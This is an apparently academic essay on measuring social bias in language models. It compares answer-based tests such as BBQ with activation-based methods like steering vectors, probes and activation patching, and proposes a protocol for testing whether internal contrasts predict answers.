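An input contrast between names does not measure any judgement about the people who have them. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, by Keren Fuentes and Aaron Mueller, comes closer to measuring such a judgement. Fuentes and Mueller averaged activations over sentences by an expert, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and subtracted the average for sentences by a novice. The difference gives a direction, and a prompt's expertise score is how far its final activation extends along it.

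They measured behaviour by the reading level of the model's answer, averaged over two formulas that use sentence length, word length and the share of unfamiliar words. They reasoned that a model might write more simply for a user it represents as less expert, as people do. Steering along the expertise direction did raise the reading level.

Fuentes and Mueller asked three instruction-tuned models 100 questions about each of 20 occupations. After each question, the user gave one piece of information, such as "For reference, I'm a woman." The models gave five answers per question, so each group received 10,000 answers.

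The expertise score was higher for adults than for children, as it should be, but it also varied with race. Gemma-2-2B gave White and Black users higher scores than Hispanic and Asian users, while Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. These differences do not follow a single stereotype. Reading level hardly varied with race or gender but did vary with socio-economic status.

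The caption of their main results figure makes this contrast harder to assess. The figure shows both expertise scores and reading levels, and the caption reports no significant differences for gender and race without specifying which measure it means. The surrounding text suggests that it means only reading level, which would repeat the main finding. If it also covers the expertise scores, there was no significant internal difference by race or gender to contrast with the even answers.

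Reading level may also be too blunt a measure. Fuentes and Mueller capped answers at 100 tokens, so the formulas scored only the opening, and many of the Gemma models' answers open with a stock phrase and a heading. The formulas would also fail to detect that an answer is patronising or leaves out the more advanced options. On a set of texts rewritten for learners of English, the combined measure rose only from 8.8 for the elementary versions to 10.7 for the advanced ones. It still detected differences by age and education, though, and a breakdown by race found a small but consistent difference in favour of Asian users, so the answers were not perfectly even on this measure.

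A further problem is that the two measures have different units. Fuentes and Mueller report fewer and smaller effects on reading level, but one is a length in activation space and the other a school grade. Their steering experiment could provide a conversion. If a push that raises the expertise score by $\Delta E_{\text{push}}$ raises the reading level by $\Delta L_{\text{push}}$, then a difference of $\Delta E$ between two groups should change the reading level by about

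$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\Delta L_{\text{push}}}{\Delta E_{\text{push}}}\,\Delta E.$$

Suppose a push raises the score by 50 and the reading level by one grade. A difference of 0.5 between groups would then predict a difference of only 0.01 grades, which would be hard to detect. Finding similar reading levels across groups would therefore be no reason to think that the model was suppressing anything. Fuentes and Mueller don't make this comparison.

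Their second task was hiring. Each model received 111 résumés for an IT job and answered "Yes" or "No" to each candidate. Each résumé appeared under four names, which varied the candidate's race and gender. They tested the general expertise direction and also a direction for fit with the job, computed from résumés that matched a role and résumés that did not. The table gives the percentage of candidates hired.

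| Model | Direction | Steered towards | No steering | Steered against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | General expertise | 74.6 | 49.6 | 24.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Fit with the job | 50.7 | 48.9 | 39.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | General expertise | 78.4 | 78.4 | 52.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Fit with the job | 81.1 | 78.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | General expertise | 98.9 | 95.3 | 41.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | Fit with the job | 100.0 | 95.3 | 2.7 |

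Both directions could change decisions, and hiring rates did not differ significantly by race or gender. Fuentes and Mueller's appendix reports no significant differences between groups in the scores along either direction. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, the four groups' average expertise scores ranged only from 34.91 to 35.07. The largest gap was in Gemma-2-9B's scores for fit with the job, about 16.0 for Black candidates and 15.4 for White candidates. Fuentes and Mueller present the hiring task as another hidden difference, in which the internal signals vary between groups while the decisions do not, but these figures are better evidence that even answers can go with even representations, at least along the two directions measured.

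The reversed pattern in Llama-3-8B, where rejected candidates often had the higher expertise scores, depends on few cases. The model rejected only 21 of 444 applications, and because each résumé appeared four times, the rejections could come from as few as six résumés. The average expertise scores were 0.17 for rejected candidates and 0.16 for accepted ones.

### Opposite leanings, and a case of agreement

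Answers and activations can also lean in opposite directions. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) examined models that process both images and text. When an image left a person's gender unclear and the models had to choose, they answered "male" for most occupations. For florists, nurses and preschool teachers, the models' internal representations leaned female, yet some or most of the models still answered "male" at least sometimes.

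The study concludes that the models have learned not to express a bias that is still there. It also claims that alignment, the later training meant to make a model's behaviour safe and helpful, masks the underlying representations without modifying them. But its own comparison of models before and after alignment showed that alignment amplified the internal asymmetry. The models' answers also leaned male, so the models were not hiding the female association behind even answers.

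By contrast, *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) found that the contrasts in answers and activations changed together. It estimated, layer by layer, how alignment changed the effect of demographic information on hiring decisions, with positive values favouring the marginalised group. The changes were close to zero in early layers. At the last layer they were +0.440 for race, +0.267 for gender and −0.083 for disability, following the same pattern as the differences in the models' answers.

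Some of this agreement is expected, because the internal measure is itself an effect on the decision and the model computes its answer in the last layer. The change for disability was +0.049 when averaged over all layers, so even its sign depends on which layers are included.

### Less representation of race, more biased pairings

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that a model that represented race less gave more racially biased answers. We would expect it to give fewer if biased answers needed an internal representation of the group.

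The study used 9,232 prompts, many of which included "black" and "white" without making clear whether these were colours or races. Implicit prompts asked a model to label each of two other words, such as "wallet" and "revolver", with "black" or "white". Explicit prompts asked whether it agreed that black goes with revolver and white with wallet. An unbiased model would link black with the negative word in half of the implicit prompts and almost never agree with the explicit statement. In Llama 3 70B, alignment reduced biased responses from 49.6 to 8.1 per cent on explicit prompts but raised them from 64.1 to 91.4 per cent on implicit prompts.

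To see what the words represented, Sun and colleagues used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. They took the activations for "black" and "white" from the original prompts and inserted them into a prompt that asked whether a word referred to race or colour. Their "race-blind" score is the resulting change in the probability of "color" minus the change in the probability of "race", averaged over layers. A positive score means that the activation was read more as a colour. These are the scores for implicit prompts in Llama 3 8B:

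| Words in the original prompt | Aligned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" without explanation | 0.188 | −0.022 |
| "Black" and "white", described as colours | 0.189 | −0.022 |
| Names associated with Black or White people | −0.345 | −0.038 |

In the aligned model, the unexplained words scored almost the same as words for colours, while they scored close to neutral in the base model. According to the introduction, aligned models are 52.2 per cent less likely to interpret the words as race in ambiguous contexts, but the patching section does not show how this figure was calculated.

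Sun and colleagues suggest that representing race triggers the safeguards a model learns during alignment, so a model that represents only colour never activates them. If so, adding a representation of race should reduce the bias. They replaced the two words' activations in the aligned 8B model with those from the phrase "Race: black and white", and the share of biased pairings fell from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent. Fine-tuning the model to treat the words as races reduced the share to 42.4 per cent, slightly below an even split. In both experiments, changes to early layers reduced the bias most. A debiasing method that removed race from the activations could therefore make these answers more biased.

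It is unclear, though, whether the pairings were ever about race. English has many negative associations with the colour black, and the model may have reproduced those. When the prompt described the words as colours, the aligned 70B model still gave 93.6 per cent biased pairings. With names such as DeShawn and Jake, the share was 38.5 per cent, so the model leaned against the stereotype. If that is the explanation, the answers do have a matching difference in activations, but it concerns colours and their associations, so a researcher who looked only for race would miss it.

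The evidence for the safeguard explanation also comes from two different models. Sun and colleagues ran the main behavioural test on the 70B model, but the patching and interventions on the 8B model. The aligned 8B model gave biased responses to 61.1 per cent of explicit prompts, compared with 8.1 per cent for the 70B model, so its safeguards were weak even when the bias was stated openly. A second method, in which a model describes its own activations in words, partly addresses this mismatch because its published examples come from the 70B model. It produced 74.4 per cent fewer interpretations about race on implicit prompts after alignment.

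Sun and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned 8B models on 1,080 BBQ questions about race and ethnicity. Fine-tuning only the early layers reduced the share of biased answers from 46.5 to 26.4 per cent. Without the shares of the other answers, one can't tell how much of this drop came from a weaker preference and how much from abstention. Fine-tuning also made the models more likely to reply without answering. This happened in 0.7 per cent of responses before fine-tuning, compared with 3.7 per cent for the early-layer version and about 17 per cent for the other two.

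### Similar activations, unequal accuracy

Answers can also change greatly when the overall change in activations is unremarkable. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested models on 1,200 problems in programming, logic, mathematics and planning, each written in both Standard American English and African American English. These problems have no stereotyped answer, so the answer contrast is a difference in accuracy. Eight models attempted the problems with and without step-by-step reasoning, and in all sixteen cases accuracy was 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points lower in African American English.

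Yang compared the change of dialect with other alterations, such as dropped letters and translations into other languages. For each altered text, she averaged the activations over all tokens and measured the cosine similarity between this average and the original text's. For every alteration, similarity was low in the early layers, rose in the middle layers and fell near the output. At the last layer, the dialect versions were closer to the originals than the texts produced by ten of the eleven other alterations. Yet African American English reduced accuracy by 3.09 points, while noise and translation reduced it by 0.04 to 1.23 points.

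The activations did differ by dialect, since a linear classifier could identify the dialect from the activation at the answer step with at least 99 per cent accuracy in all nine models tested. But overall similarity failed as a guide to the effect on answers. Like the similarity scores for base and tuned models, it can miss the few directions that affect the answer, and averaging over tokens can dilute a difference at the position where the model answers.

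The accuracy loss of 3.09 points is also what Yang reports for GPT-5.5 with step-by-step reasoning, and she had no access to that model's activations. This may be a coincidence, but it leaves some doubt about whether the accuracy figure and the similarity curves describe the same models. The open models had similar losses in the main accuracy test, so the basic contrast probably holds. However, the comparison covers too few alterations to establish how accuracy loss and similarity correlate in general.

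### Should an unexpressed difference be called bias?

The studies disagree partly because they define bias differently. Fuentes and Mueller define it as a mechanism by which irrelevant attributes, such as race or gender, inform a model's internal reasoning about a person's abilities. By this definition, an effect on the expertise score counts as bias even if no answer changes. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. By their standard, pairing "black" with "revolver" is biased even if the model represents only colours, but an expertise score that never affects an answer is not biased, because nobody perceives it.

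One argument for calling unexpressed differences bias is that developers sometimes use a model's internal vectors rather than its answers. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* points out that many systems reuse these vectors for image search, ranking and automated screening. If the vectors for pictures of nurses lean female, a search engine that uses them may favour women even if the model generates no text.

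Even answers may also depend on a safeguard that could fail, so Tripathy and Buckmann consider a model that suppresses a racial difference less safe than one without the difference. Refusals raise a similar concern because they can also hide a preference.

However, a representation of a group can be useful. Tripathy and Buckmann leave open whether developers should remove demographic representations, which may support legitimate personalisation and help with other tasks. The results from Sun and colleagues are a stronger objection to counting every such representation as bias, because adding a representation of race made the answers less biased.

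There is also disagreement about which attributes are irrelevant. Fuentes and Mueller argue that race, gender and socio-economic status should not affect a rational assessor's estimate of expertise when profession and education are held constant, but their simplest prompts mention neither profession nor education. A user who says only that they have a low income has given some evidence about their likely training, so a change in the model's estimate of their expertise might be ordinary inference. If so, adding the user's occupation should reduce the differences between groups. It generally did in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, but it often increased them in Gemma-2-9B.

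A defender of the wider definition can reply that judging a person by their group is unfair even when the inference is statistically sound. BBQ applies a similar principle to answers, since the average results of girls and boys would not justify naming the girl in the maths question. On this view, a lower internal estimate of a girl's ability is the same error at an earlier stage. Critics can respond that BBQ penalises answers because they can harm people, and that an estimate does no such harm if it doesn't affect how anyone is treated.

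The word "bias" is easier to justify when the internal difference concerns a judgement about people, such as how competent they are. The expertise scores come closer to such a judgement than the mortgage vector. That vector is only the average difference between two sets of names, and its connection to creditworthiness depends on steering with the vector at many times its natural size.

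## How can one test whether an activation contrast predicts answers?

Four kinds of test can help show whether the difference represented by an activation vector ordinarily affects a model's answers. A researcher can compare many models, predict one model's answers to new questions from its activations, change the activations and measure the effect on the answers, or exchange activations between two versions of a model. The evidence gets stronger roughly in that order. Steering along the vector at many times its natural size cannot show that the difference ordinarily affects the answers.

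### Comparing models

The oldest approach computes one bias score from each model's representations (an intrinsic score) and another from its results on a task (an extrinsic score), then correlates the two across models. Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, compared such scores for 19 language models. The scores did not necessarily correlate, even after corrections for mismatched definitions of bias, noisy test data and differences in experimental set-up. But with 19 models, a single correlation has to exceed about 0.46 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so a study of this size can miss a moderate relationship.

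Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, suggest why the correlation may be missing. They report that earlier work found that debiasing static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, did not correlate with less bias on tasks. They instead reduced bias on a task and then examined the representations. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to predict people's occupations from their biographies and to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Their main intrinsic score measured how easily a probe could learn gender from the representations.

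The scores correlated strongly for pronouns but less so for occupations, where each of two debiasing methods greatly reduced one measure but not the other. One method dropped training examples until each occupation had as many women as men. It cut a measure of bias in the predictions from 0.76 to 0.32, but the probe score fell only from 4.12 to 3.57, not a significant change. The other method removed names and gendered words from the training texts. It cut the probe score to 1.70 but left the bias in the predictions at 0.70.

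When Orgad and colleagues then retrained only the classification layer of the first of these models, its bias rose back to 0.70. The balanced data had mostly changed how the classifier used the representations. In a separate experiment, they kept the language model frozen and trained only a classifier on balanced data, and the bias was still only 0.15. Since the representations could not have changed, the whole reduction came from the classifier.

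Retraining the classification layer also raised the correlation for occupations. This suggests that a representation can indicate what a new readout could do with it, which is useful to anyone who plans to fine-tune the model. It does not show that the representation predicts the model's current answers.

Current chat models make such comparisons harder. Many of them answer "unknown" to nearly every ambiguous question, so their answer scores hardly vary. The intrinsic scores may not vary either. In *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), for example, a probe could tell true negated statements from false ones perfectly in all six base models, while the models' own answers ranged from perfect to worse than chance. A score that is the same for every model cannot correlate with anything. Comparing the models' directions does not help, because separately trained models have unrelated coordinates.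 *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found an average cosine of 0.01 between the steering directions of Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B for the same kinds of bias.

Even a strong correlation could come from a third factor. For instance, larger models may both encode gender more clearly and guess more often. The lack of a correlation may only mean that the two scores measure different biases. Neither result would show which questions a particular model will answer in a biased way.

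### Predicting answers to new questions

Within one model, a researcher can ask whether the activation on a question predicts the answer to it. Counting changed answers is an inefficient way to do this. Suppose we alter one detail in each of 200 ambiguous questions and sort the resulting pairs by how far the activation moved. Of the 100 pairs with the larger movement, 12 change their answer. Of the 100 with the smaller movement, 10 do. The difference is 2 percentage points, with a standard error of

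$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{100} + \frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{100}} \approx 0.044,$$

or 4.4 points. The 95 per cent interval runs from about −7 to +11 points, so the data fit both no link at all and a doubling of the rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points, we would need about 3,800 pairs in each group.

The options' scores contain more information than the answers, because they can move without crossing a threshold. They also make it possible to separate the two tendencies that an answer-sorted contrast mixes. For question $i$, let

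$$p_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(\ell_S - \ell_A), \qquad c_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(\ell_S + \ell_A) - \ell_U.$$

In the earlier toy model, these are exactly the preference for the stereotyped person and the commitment to naming anyone. If $\hat v$ is the direction under test, scaled to length one, and $a_i = \hat v \cdot h_i$ is how far the activation extends along it, one can fit

$$p_i = \beta a_i + \gamma c_i + \delta o_i + \theta_{t(i)} + \varepsilon_i,$$

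where $o_i$ records whether the stereotyped person comes first, $\theta_{t(i)}$ is a separate intercept for each template, and $\varepsilon_i$ is what remains unexplained. The coefficient of interest is $\beta$. A second regression, with $c_i$ as the outcome, tests whether the direction predicts commitment instead.

Without the intercepts, the direction could appear to predict biased answers only because it distinguishes topics on which the model is more biased. The researcher should also fit $\hat v$ on some templates and run the regression on others, because with thousands of entries per activation, some direction can separate a few hundred questions under almost any labelling. Each BBQ template yields an average of about 180 similar questions, so treating them as independent would make the confidence interval far too narrow. Resampling whole templates avoids this, as Laubrock does with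 groups of related texts.

A reliably positive $\beta$ means that the direction carries information about answers to unseen questions. The direction could still merely correlate with whatever determines the answer, like the unused feature in the covariance example. A $\beta$ close to zero is evidence only against this direction at this layer and position.

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, ran a version of this test on an effect from behavioural economics. People tend to take more risk after a loss that exists only on paper than after one they have settled. Walsh and Barkett wrote pairs of prompts in which a gain or loss was either open or settled, and asked Gemma 3 4B for a wager of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. They computed an input contrast at layer 18 from 756 pairs. It ordered 91 per cent of the pairs in a validation set correctly,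 and 81 per cent of the pairs that asked for a wager.

The direction seemed at first to predict behaviour, since wagers were 84 francs higher for each standard deviation along it. Once Walsh and Barkett controlled for the type of scenario, the amount at stake and other features of the prompt, the figure dropped to 5 francs and was no longer significant. One control was the prompt's role in its pair. If that means whether the outcome was open or settled, the regression removes the difference that the direction captures and tests only whether the activation helps predict the wager once that difference is known.

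Their comparison within pairs avoids this problem. The difference in activation between the two prompts correlated at 0.072 with the difference in wagers and at 0.001 with the difference in risk level. With 324 pairs, the 95 per cent interval for the wager correlation runs from about −0.04 to 0.18, which rules out a strong link but not a weak one. The regression on risk level is less clear than Walsh and Barkett's summary suggests, because adding the controls raised the p-value from 0.021 to 0.053 but barely changed the coefficient (0.136 before, 0.134 after).

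### Before or after the answer

A direction can also fail to predict answers because the researcher took it from the wrong place in the text. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes detection features, which register a behaviour already in the text, from prediction features, which indicate what the model is likely to do next. An option-text contrast captures detection features, because the researcher has already written the answer into the prompt.

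Kortukov and colleagues studied six behaviours, including refusing a request and siding with a user who was in the wrong, in four models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They cut each response off after every sentence, let the model finish it ten times, and recorded the share of endings that contained the behaviour. They then trained a linear probe to predict this share from the activation at the end of the sentence, and tested it on separate examples. The probe identified the more likely outcome in 64 to 91 per cent of cases, depending on the model and task, and exceeded 70 per cent in 20 of the 24 combinations.

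Another probe, trained only on activations from the finished answers, predicted the outcome less well on every task, though the gap narrowed towards the end of the reasoning. Kortukov and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of feature are distinct, but the probes were also trained at different positions. Activations in a final answer may have a different average or scale from those in the middle of a chain of reasoning, which could make a probe fail even if the same feature were present in both places.

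The probes' average error was between 0.1 and 0.3, and some of this comes from sampling noise in the target. If the true chance of a behaviour is one half, a share estimated from ten endings is off by 0.12 on average, so even a perfect probe would appear to make errors of that size.

The text alone may also predict the outcome. In one example, the model complied 70 per cent of the time when the response opened with "Okay" and 40 per cent of the time when it opened with "Alright". A classifier given only the words would test for this, but the baselines in the main results, random guesses and the dataset average, do not. When Laubrock trained probes to recognise AI-written text, classifiers based on word frequencies did as well or better. For BBQ, the equivalent check is whether the activation predicts the model's preference better than the wording of the question does.

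### Changing the activation

An intervention can show that a direction affects the answer, provided that its strength is realistic and its controls are fair. For pairs of prompts $x_i$ and $x_i'$, the natural strength is the average gap along the direction,

$$\alpha_{\text{nat}} = \operatorname*{mean}_i\; \hat v \cdot \big(h(x_i) - h(x_i')\big),$$

measured on the prompts where the researcher intends to steer.

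Laubrock's steering experiment has unusually careful controls. It compares the direction under test with 50 random directions, drawn from the 20 dimensions along which the activations vary most, and with 50 differences in means between random halves of the texts. Both kinds of control lie where activations vary. An arbitrary random direction mostly does not, so it is a weaker control. Laubrock moved activations by two standard deviations and recorded how many stayed within the range of the observed texts. As a positive control, Laubrock also tested the direction along which the model's own answers vary, since a null result for another direction is only weak evidence if even this one has no effect.

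*CogBias* shows why such controls matter. Huang and colleagues studied four families of bias in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, using BBQ to test social bias. In their first attempt, only the unbiased condition included an instruction to think carefully. The probes reached more than 99 per cent accuracy even at the lowest layer, and Huang and colleagues realised that the probes were detecting the instruction. In the revised version, they included an instruction in both conditions, telling the model in one that demographic information is a useful cue and in the other that it does not reliably predict how individuals behave.

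The probes for social bias still averaged 94 per cent accuracy. Huang and colleagues treat very high accuracy in early layers as a sign that a probe is detecting wording, yet the best layer for social bias in Llama was layer 2. The contrast also compares two instructions about how to use demographic information, so subtracting it may have the same effect as giving the model the more cautious instruction.

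Subtracting the learned directions lowered the bias scores by 26 to 32 per cent. Subtracting random directions, or directions at right angles to the learned ones, also lowered the scores, and the learned directions lowered them by only 1.6 per cent more. Almost all of the effect therefore seems to come from changing the activations in any direction. A direction learned from one family of bias also worked about as well on the others. Huang and colleagues read this transfer as evidence of a broad structure related to bias, but the results with random directions make general disruption at least as plausible an explanation.

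For BBQ, Huang and colleagues count any definite answer to an ambiguous question as biased, so their bias score is just the answer rate. It improves even if an intervention merely disrupts the model so that it stops giving usable answers. Random directions had almost no effect in the experiments by Li and colleagues, but those experiments removed each direction instead of subtracting a fixed vector, and removing a random direction changes the activations little.

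Walsh and Barkett's steering experiment had the opposite outcome. They added the direction for open and settled outcomes at the last position of the prompt, at strengths from −50 to 150. The natural gap on these prompts averaged 137. If they measured that gap along the same unit-length direction, the strengths covered a sensible range, from about a third of the gap to slightly more than all of it. Steering by +50 raised the average wager by 7 francs, and steering by −50 raised it by 12. The median change was zero at every strength. A direction that controlled the wager should have raised it in one case and lowered it in the other.

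Walsh and Barkett's positive control was too weak to be conclusive. They had the model label each scenario as open or settled while steering it with a closely related direction. The share of "settled" labels rose from 12 per cent at −100 to 20 per cent at +100, but only about 52 per cent of the labels were correct with or without steering. The model's labels barely reflected the distinction, although the direction ordered most of the pairs correctly. These results are consistent with the model barely using the representation, at least at this layer and position. Steering at another layer, or at several positions at once, might give a different result.

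*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* found effects where ordinary tests found little, then checked one of them with new inputs. The auditors scaled each steering vector so that strengths from −1 to 1 covered the range of gender or race signals in a separate set of texts. They moved every activation to a neutral point on this scale, then steered it in either direction and measured how the model's output changed. In one task, models judged whether 1,000 loan applicants were good or bad credit risks.

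| Model | Gender stated | Steering | Names used by one gender only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −5.11 | −4.26 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.36 | −2.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 | −1.17 | −0.91 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | +1.10 | −3.66 | −1.84 |

The figures are in percentage points, and a negative figure means the model predicted bad credit less often for women. Stating the applicant's gender had little effect on Llama's predictions, but steering had a much larger effect. The auditors reasoned that if the model was sensitive to gender, a stronger signal in the text should also change its predictions. They replaced the stated gender with first names, and names used by only one gender produced a gap close to the steering result. In Fin-Llama3, a model adapted to finance, steering also predicted the sign of the gap between men's and women's names, whereas stating the gender gave the opposite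 sign.

This is good evidence that an intervention can predict answers to inputs an auditor has not tried. The match in size is less certain. The steering figure is a slope, and if it is the change per unit of strength, moving from −1 to 1 would change Llama's predictions by about 10 points. The scale also comes from texts written to display gender stereotypes, and a typical loan application may contain a much weaker signal. With names whose bearers are at least 90 per cent one gender, the gap for Llama was only 1.26 points.

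To see whether steering had damaged the model's general judgement, the auditors measured how much each financial variable contributed to the variation in its predictions. Steering changed the contributions of the most important variables, such as credit history, by at most 0.01 on a scale where 1 is all of the variation. Adding names changed them by up to 0.07.

In a task about criminal convictions, changing the input supported the steering result less clearly. Steering Saul-7B, a legal model, towards the Black end of a race direction raised convictions by 19.66 points. Rewriting the defendant's words in African American English raised them by 2.91 points, but stating that the speaker was Black lowered them by 14.70. Steering with a race vector from a different dataset had an effect of only 4.62 points. Perhaps an explicit mention of race triggers a safeguard that dialect does not, but we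 can't tell from these figures alone which best represents the model's ordinary behaviour.

A further check can expose false positives like the one Makelov and colleagues constructed. The usual intervention gives one prompt the other's component along the direction. The researcher can also give both prompts the average of the two components. If the natural difference along the direction is what separates the answers, this should shrink the answer contrast. In the earlier example, the prompts had activations $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, the readout was $(1, 0)$, and the direction was $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. Both scores were zero. Setting both components along the direction to their average gives

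$$(0, 1) \to (-0.5,\ 0.5), \qquad (0, -1) \to (0.5,\ -0.5),$$

and the scores become −0.5 and 0.5. Removing the supposed cause has created a difference that was not there before, so the direction cannot have been what ordinarily connected the prompts to the answers.

### Encoding or readout?

Two versions of a model may give different answers because they encode a question differently or because they use the same information differently. Interventions within one model can't easily distinguish these explanations. Distinguishing them is easier when both versions descend from the same weights, because a researcher can then copy activations from one into the other. Laubrock did this with base models and their post-trained versions, which judged whether a human or an AI had written German texts and whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. These tasks don't involve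 social bias, but the design would also apply to tasks that do.

Laubrock reports sensitivity as $d' = \sqrt{2}\, z(\mathrm{AUC})$, where $z$ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. The results below are converted back to AUC, where 0.5 is chance. Probes on the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5 both separated true negated statements from false ones with an AUC of 1. The models' answers reached only 0.71 for OLMo 2 and 0.27 for Apertus, so Apertus tended to favour "true" more for false statements than for true ones. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, OLMo 2's answers reached 0.99 and Apertus's were essentially perfect.

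To find where the improvement came from, Laubrock ran the fine-tuned model on each prompt, copied its activations at chosen positions, and put them into the base model at the same layer. At layer 16 of 32, the activations from positions after the statement were enough to repair the answers of both base models. The activations from the statement had no effect in Apertus and a partial effect in OLMo 2, raising the AUC from 0.67 to 0.86.

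When Laubrock swept over other layers, the activations of the statement alone at layer 12 of OLMo 2 transferred 82 per cent of the improvement, as measured by $d'$. Fine-tuning had therefore changed how OLMo 2 encoded a negated statement, and the base model's upper layers could already use the new encoding. The results at layer 16 alone would have suggested that fine-tuning had changed mainly the readout. In Apertus, most of the change appeared at the positions after the statement.

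A probe can also be accurate on one kind of text and give reversed results on another. Laubrock trained a probe on statements without negation and applied it to negated ones. In the base models, it ranked most false statements above true ones, apparently because its scores depended on whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the word "not". A stereotype direction could fail in the same way if a researcher fitted it on questions about who is bad at something and applied it to questions about who is good at it.

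For judgements of authorship, post-training made answers worse on average. Probes trained on one version of a model still worked on the other at the positions of the text, but they lost much of their sensitivity at the position where the model answers. One would expect this if post-training had mainly changed the readout. In the lower layers of Apertus, however, the text's own activations carried part of the change.

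Laubrock got more direct evidence by fine-tuning the base version of OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 judgements of who had written a news article. Training with correct labels raised the AUC on new articles to almost 1, compared with 0.54 for random labels. But on students' chat messages, the AUC fell to 0.34, compared with 0.44 for random labels, apparently because features typical of AI-written news are not typical of AI-written chats.

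Laubrock tested this explanation message by message. A probe fitted on news in the original base model predicted the fine-tuned model's answers to the chats, including the wrong ones, with a rank correlation of 0.68. After training with random labels, the correlation was 0.04. A word-frequency classifier trained on the same news reached only 0.32. Probes for authorship worked about as well after the training as before, so the main change was that the answers now depended on information the model had already encoded. A small amount of training can apparently make answers depend on a direction they did not use before.

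Exchanging activations locates a difference at a given layer, but the computation that produced it may have happened earlier. A model that mixes two versions can also behave unlike either one. In a test that joined the lower layers of one version of Apertus to the upper layers of the other, one hybrid scored 0.36 on authorship, while the original versions scored 0.62 and 0.49.

The same design could be used on BBQ to test Jeong and colleagues' claim that instruction tuning enforces abstention without altering internal representations. A researcher would give the base and tuned models identical prompts and copy the tuned model's activations into the base model, once for the sentence about the girl and the boy and once for everything after it. The claim would have direct support if, at every layer, only the activations from after the sentence made the base model abstain. If the activations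 from the sentence itself made it abstain, tuning must have changed how the model encodes the situation.

### A protocol for one model and one benchmark

One can combine the tests on a model with open weights, using a benchmark such as BBQ. The maths item has two questions, "Who is bad at maths?" ($x$) and "Who is good at maths?" ($x'$). Let $m$ be the model's score for the girl minus its score for the boy. A model with the stereotype has a higher $m$ on $x$ than on $x'$, even if it answers "cannot be determined" both times.

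The two prompts also differ in the words "bad" and "good", which will change the activations regardless of what the model has learned about girls. The researcher therefore also runs a placebo version, with the same two questions about two girls, one in a red coat and one in a blue coat. The researcher fits the direction $\hat v$ on half of the templates, fixes the layer and the position just before the answer, and runs the rest of the test on the other half. Each item runs twice, with the letters assigned to the two people swapped the second time.

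The first measurement is the gap along $\hat v$ between $x$ and $x'$, minus the same gap in the placebo version. Next comes a regression of the change in $m$ on the change along $\hat v$, with the change in commitment as a control, followed by one that predicts commitment. The researcher then runs $x'$ with its component along $\hat v$ replaced by the component from $x$, and computes

$$s = \frac{\operatorname{mean}\big[\,m(x' \text{ with the component from } x) - m(x')\,\big]}{\operatorname{mean}\big[\,m(x) - m(x')\,\big]}.$$

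This is the share of the answer contrast that passes through the direction at its natural size, and it is closely related to the indirect effect in mediation analysis. To check the code, one can copy the complete activations from $x$ at every position, which should reproduce the scores for $x$ exactly. The controls are differences in means between random halves of the prompts, scaled to the same step. Averaging the two components as described above guards against effects from dormant pathways.

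The main hypotheses predict different results:

| Hypothesis | Gap on new templates | What the gap predicts | Effect of the natural-size swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers depend on the contrast | Larger than placebo | Preference | Moves preference well beyond the controls |
| The model encodes the contrast but does not use it | Larger than placebo | Neither preference nor commitment | No larger than the controls |
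| The contrast is about commitment | Larger than placebo | Commitment | Changes "unknown" answers, including on disambiguated questions |
| Two effects cancel | Larger than placebo | Little or nothing | Moves preference, though $m(x)$ and $m(x')$ are equal |
| The contrast is about topic or wording | No larger than placebo | Nothing within a template | No larger than the controls |

If two effects cancel, the denominator of $s$ is close to zero, so the researcher should report the change in $m$ itself. If the model encodes the contrast but its answers don't depend on it, testing a base version of the same model can show whether they did before tuning.

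To interpret a null result, researchers also need to choose a threshold in advance. Suppose they decide that a direction matters if it carries at least a fifth of the answer contrast. An interval for $s$ from −0.05 to 0.08 would then be evidence that the direction doesn't matter, while one from −0.1 to 0.4 would be inconclusive. More templates would narrow the interval, but more questions from the same templates would add little.

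## When should an analysis based on answers fail?

An analysis based on answers uses a model's answers as a guide to its activations. It either computes an answer-sorted contrast or takes an answer contrast as a sign that a matching activation difference exists. Seven conditions make such an analysis likely to fail. A researcher can check for most of them from answers and scores before recording any activations.

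### The model can decline to answer

If the benchmark offers an "unknown" option and the model chooses it on only some items, the answer-sorted contrast should mostly capture whether the model commits to naming someone. A direction that captures this changes the share of "unknown" answers on both ambiguous and disambiguated questions. Researchers can anticipate this problem by counting how many of the answers outside the biased set are "unknown".

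Another simple check is to tell the model plainly to abstain, as Li and colleagues did, and see how easily the answer rate changes. On BBQ's age questions, their instruction raised Qwen2.5-7B's share of "unknown" answers from 2.1 to 23.4 per cent.

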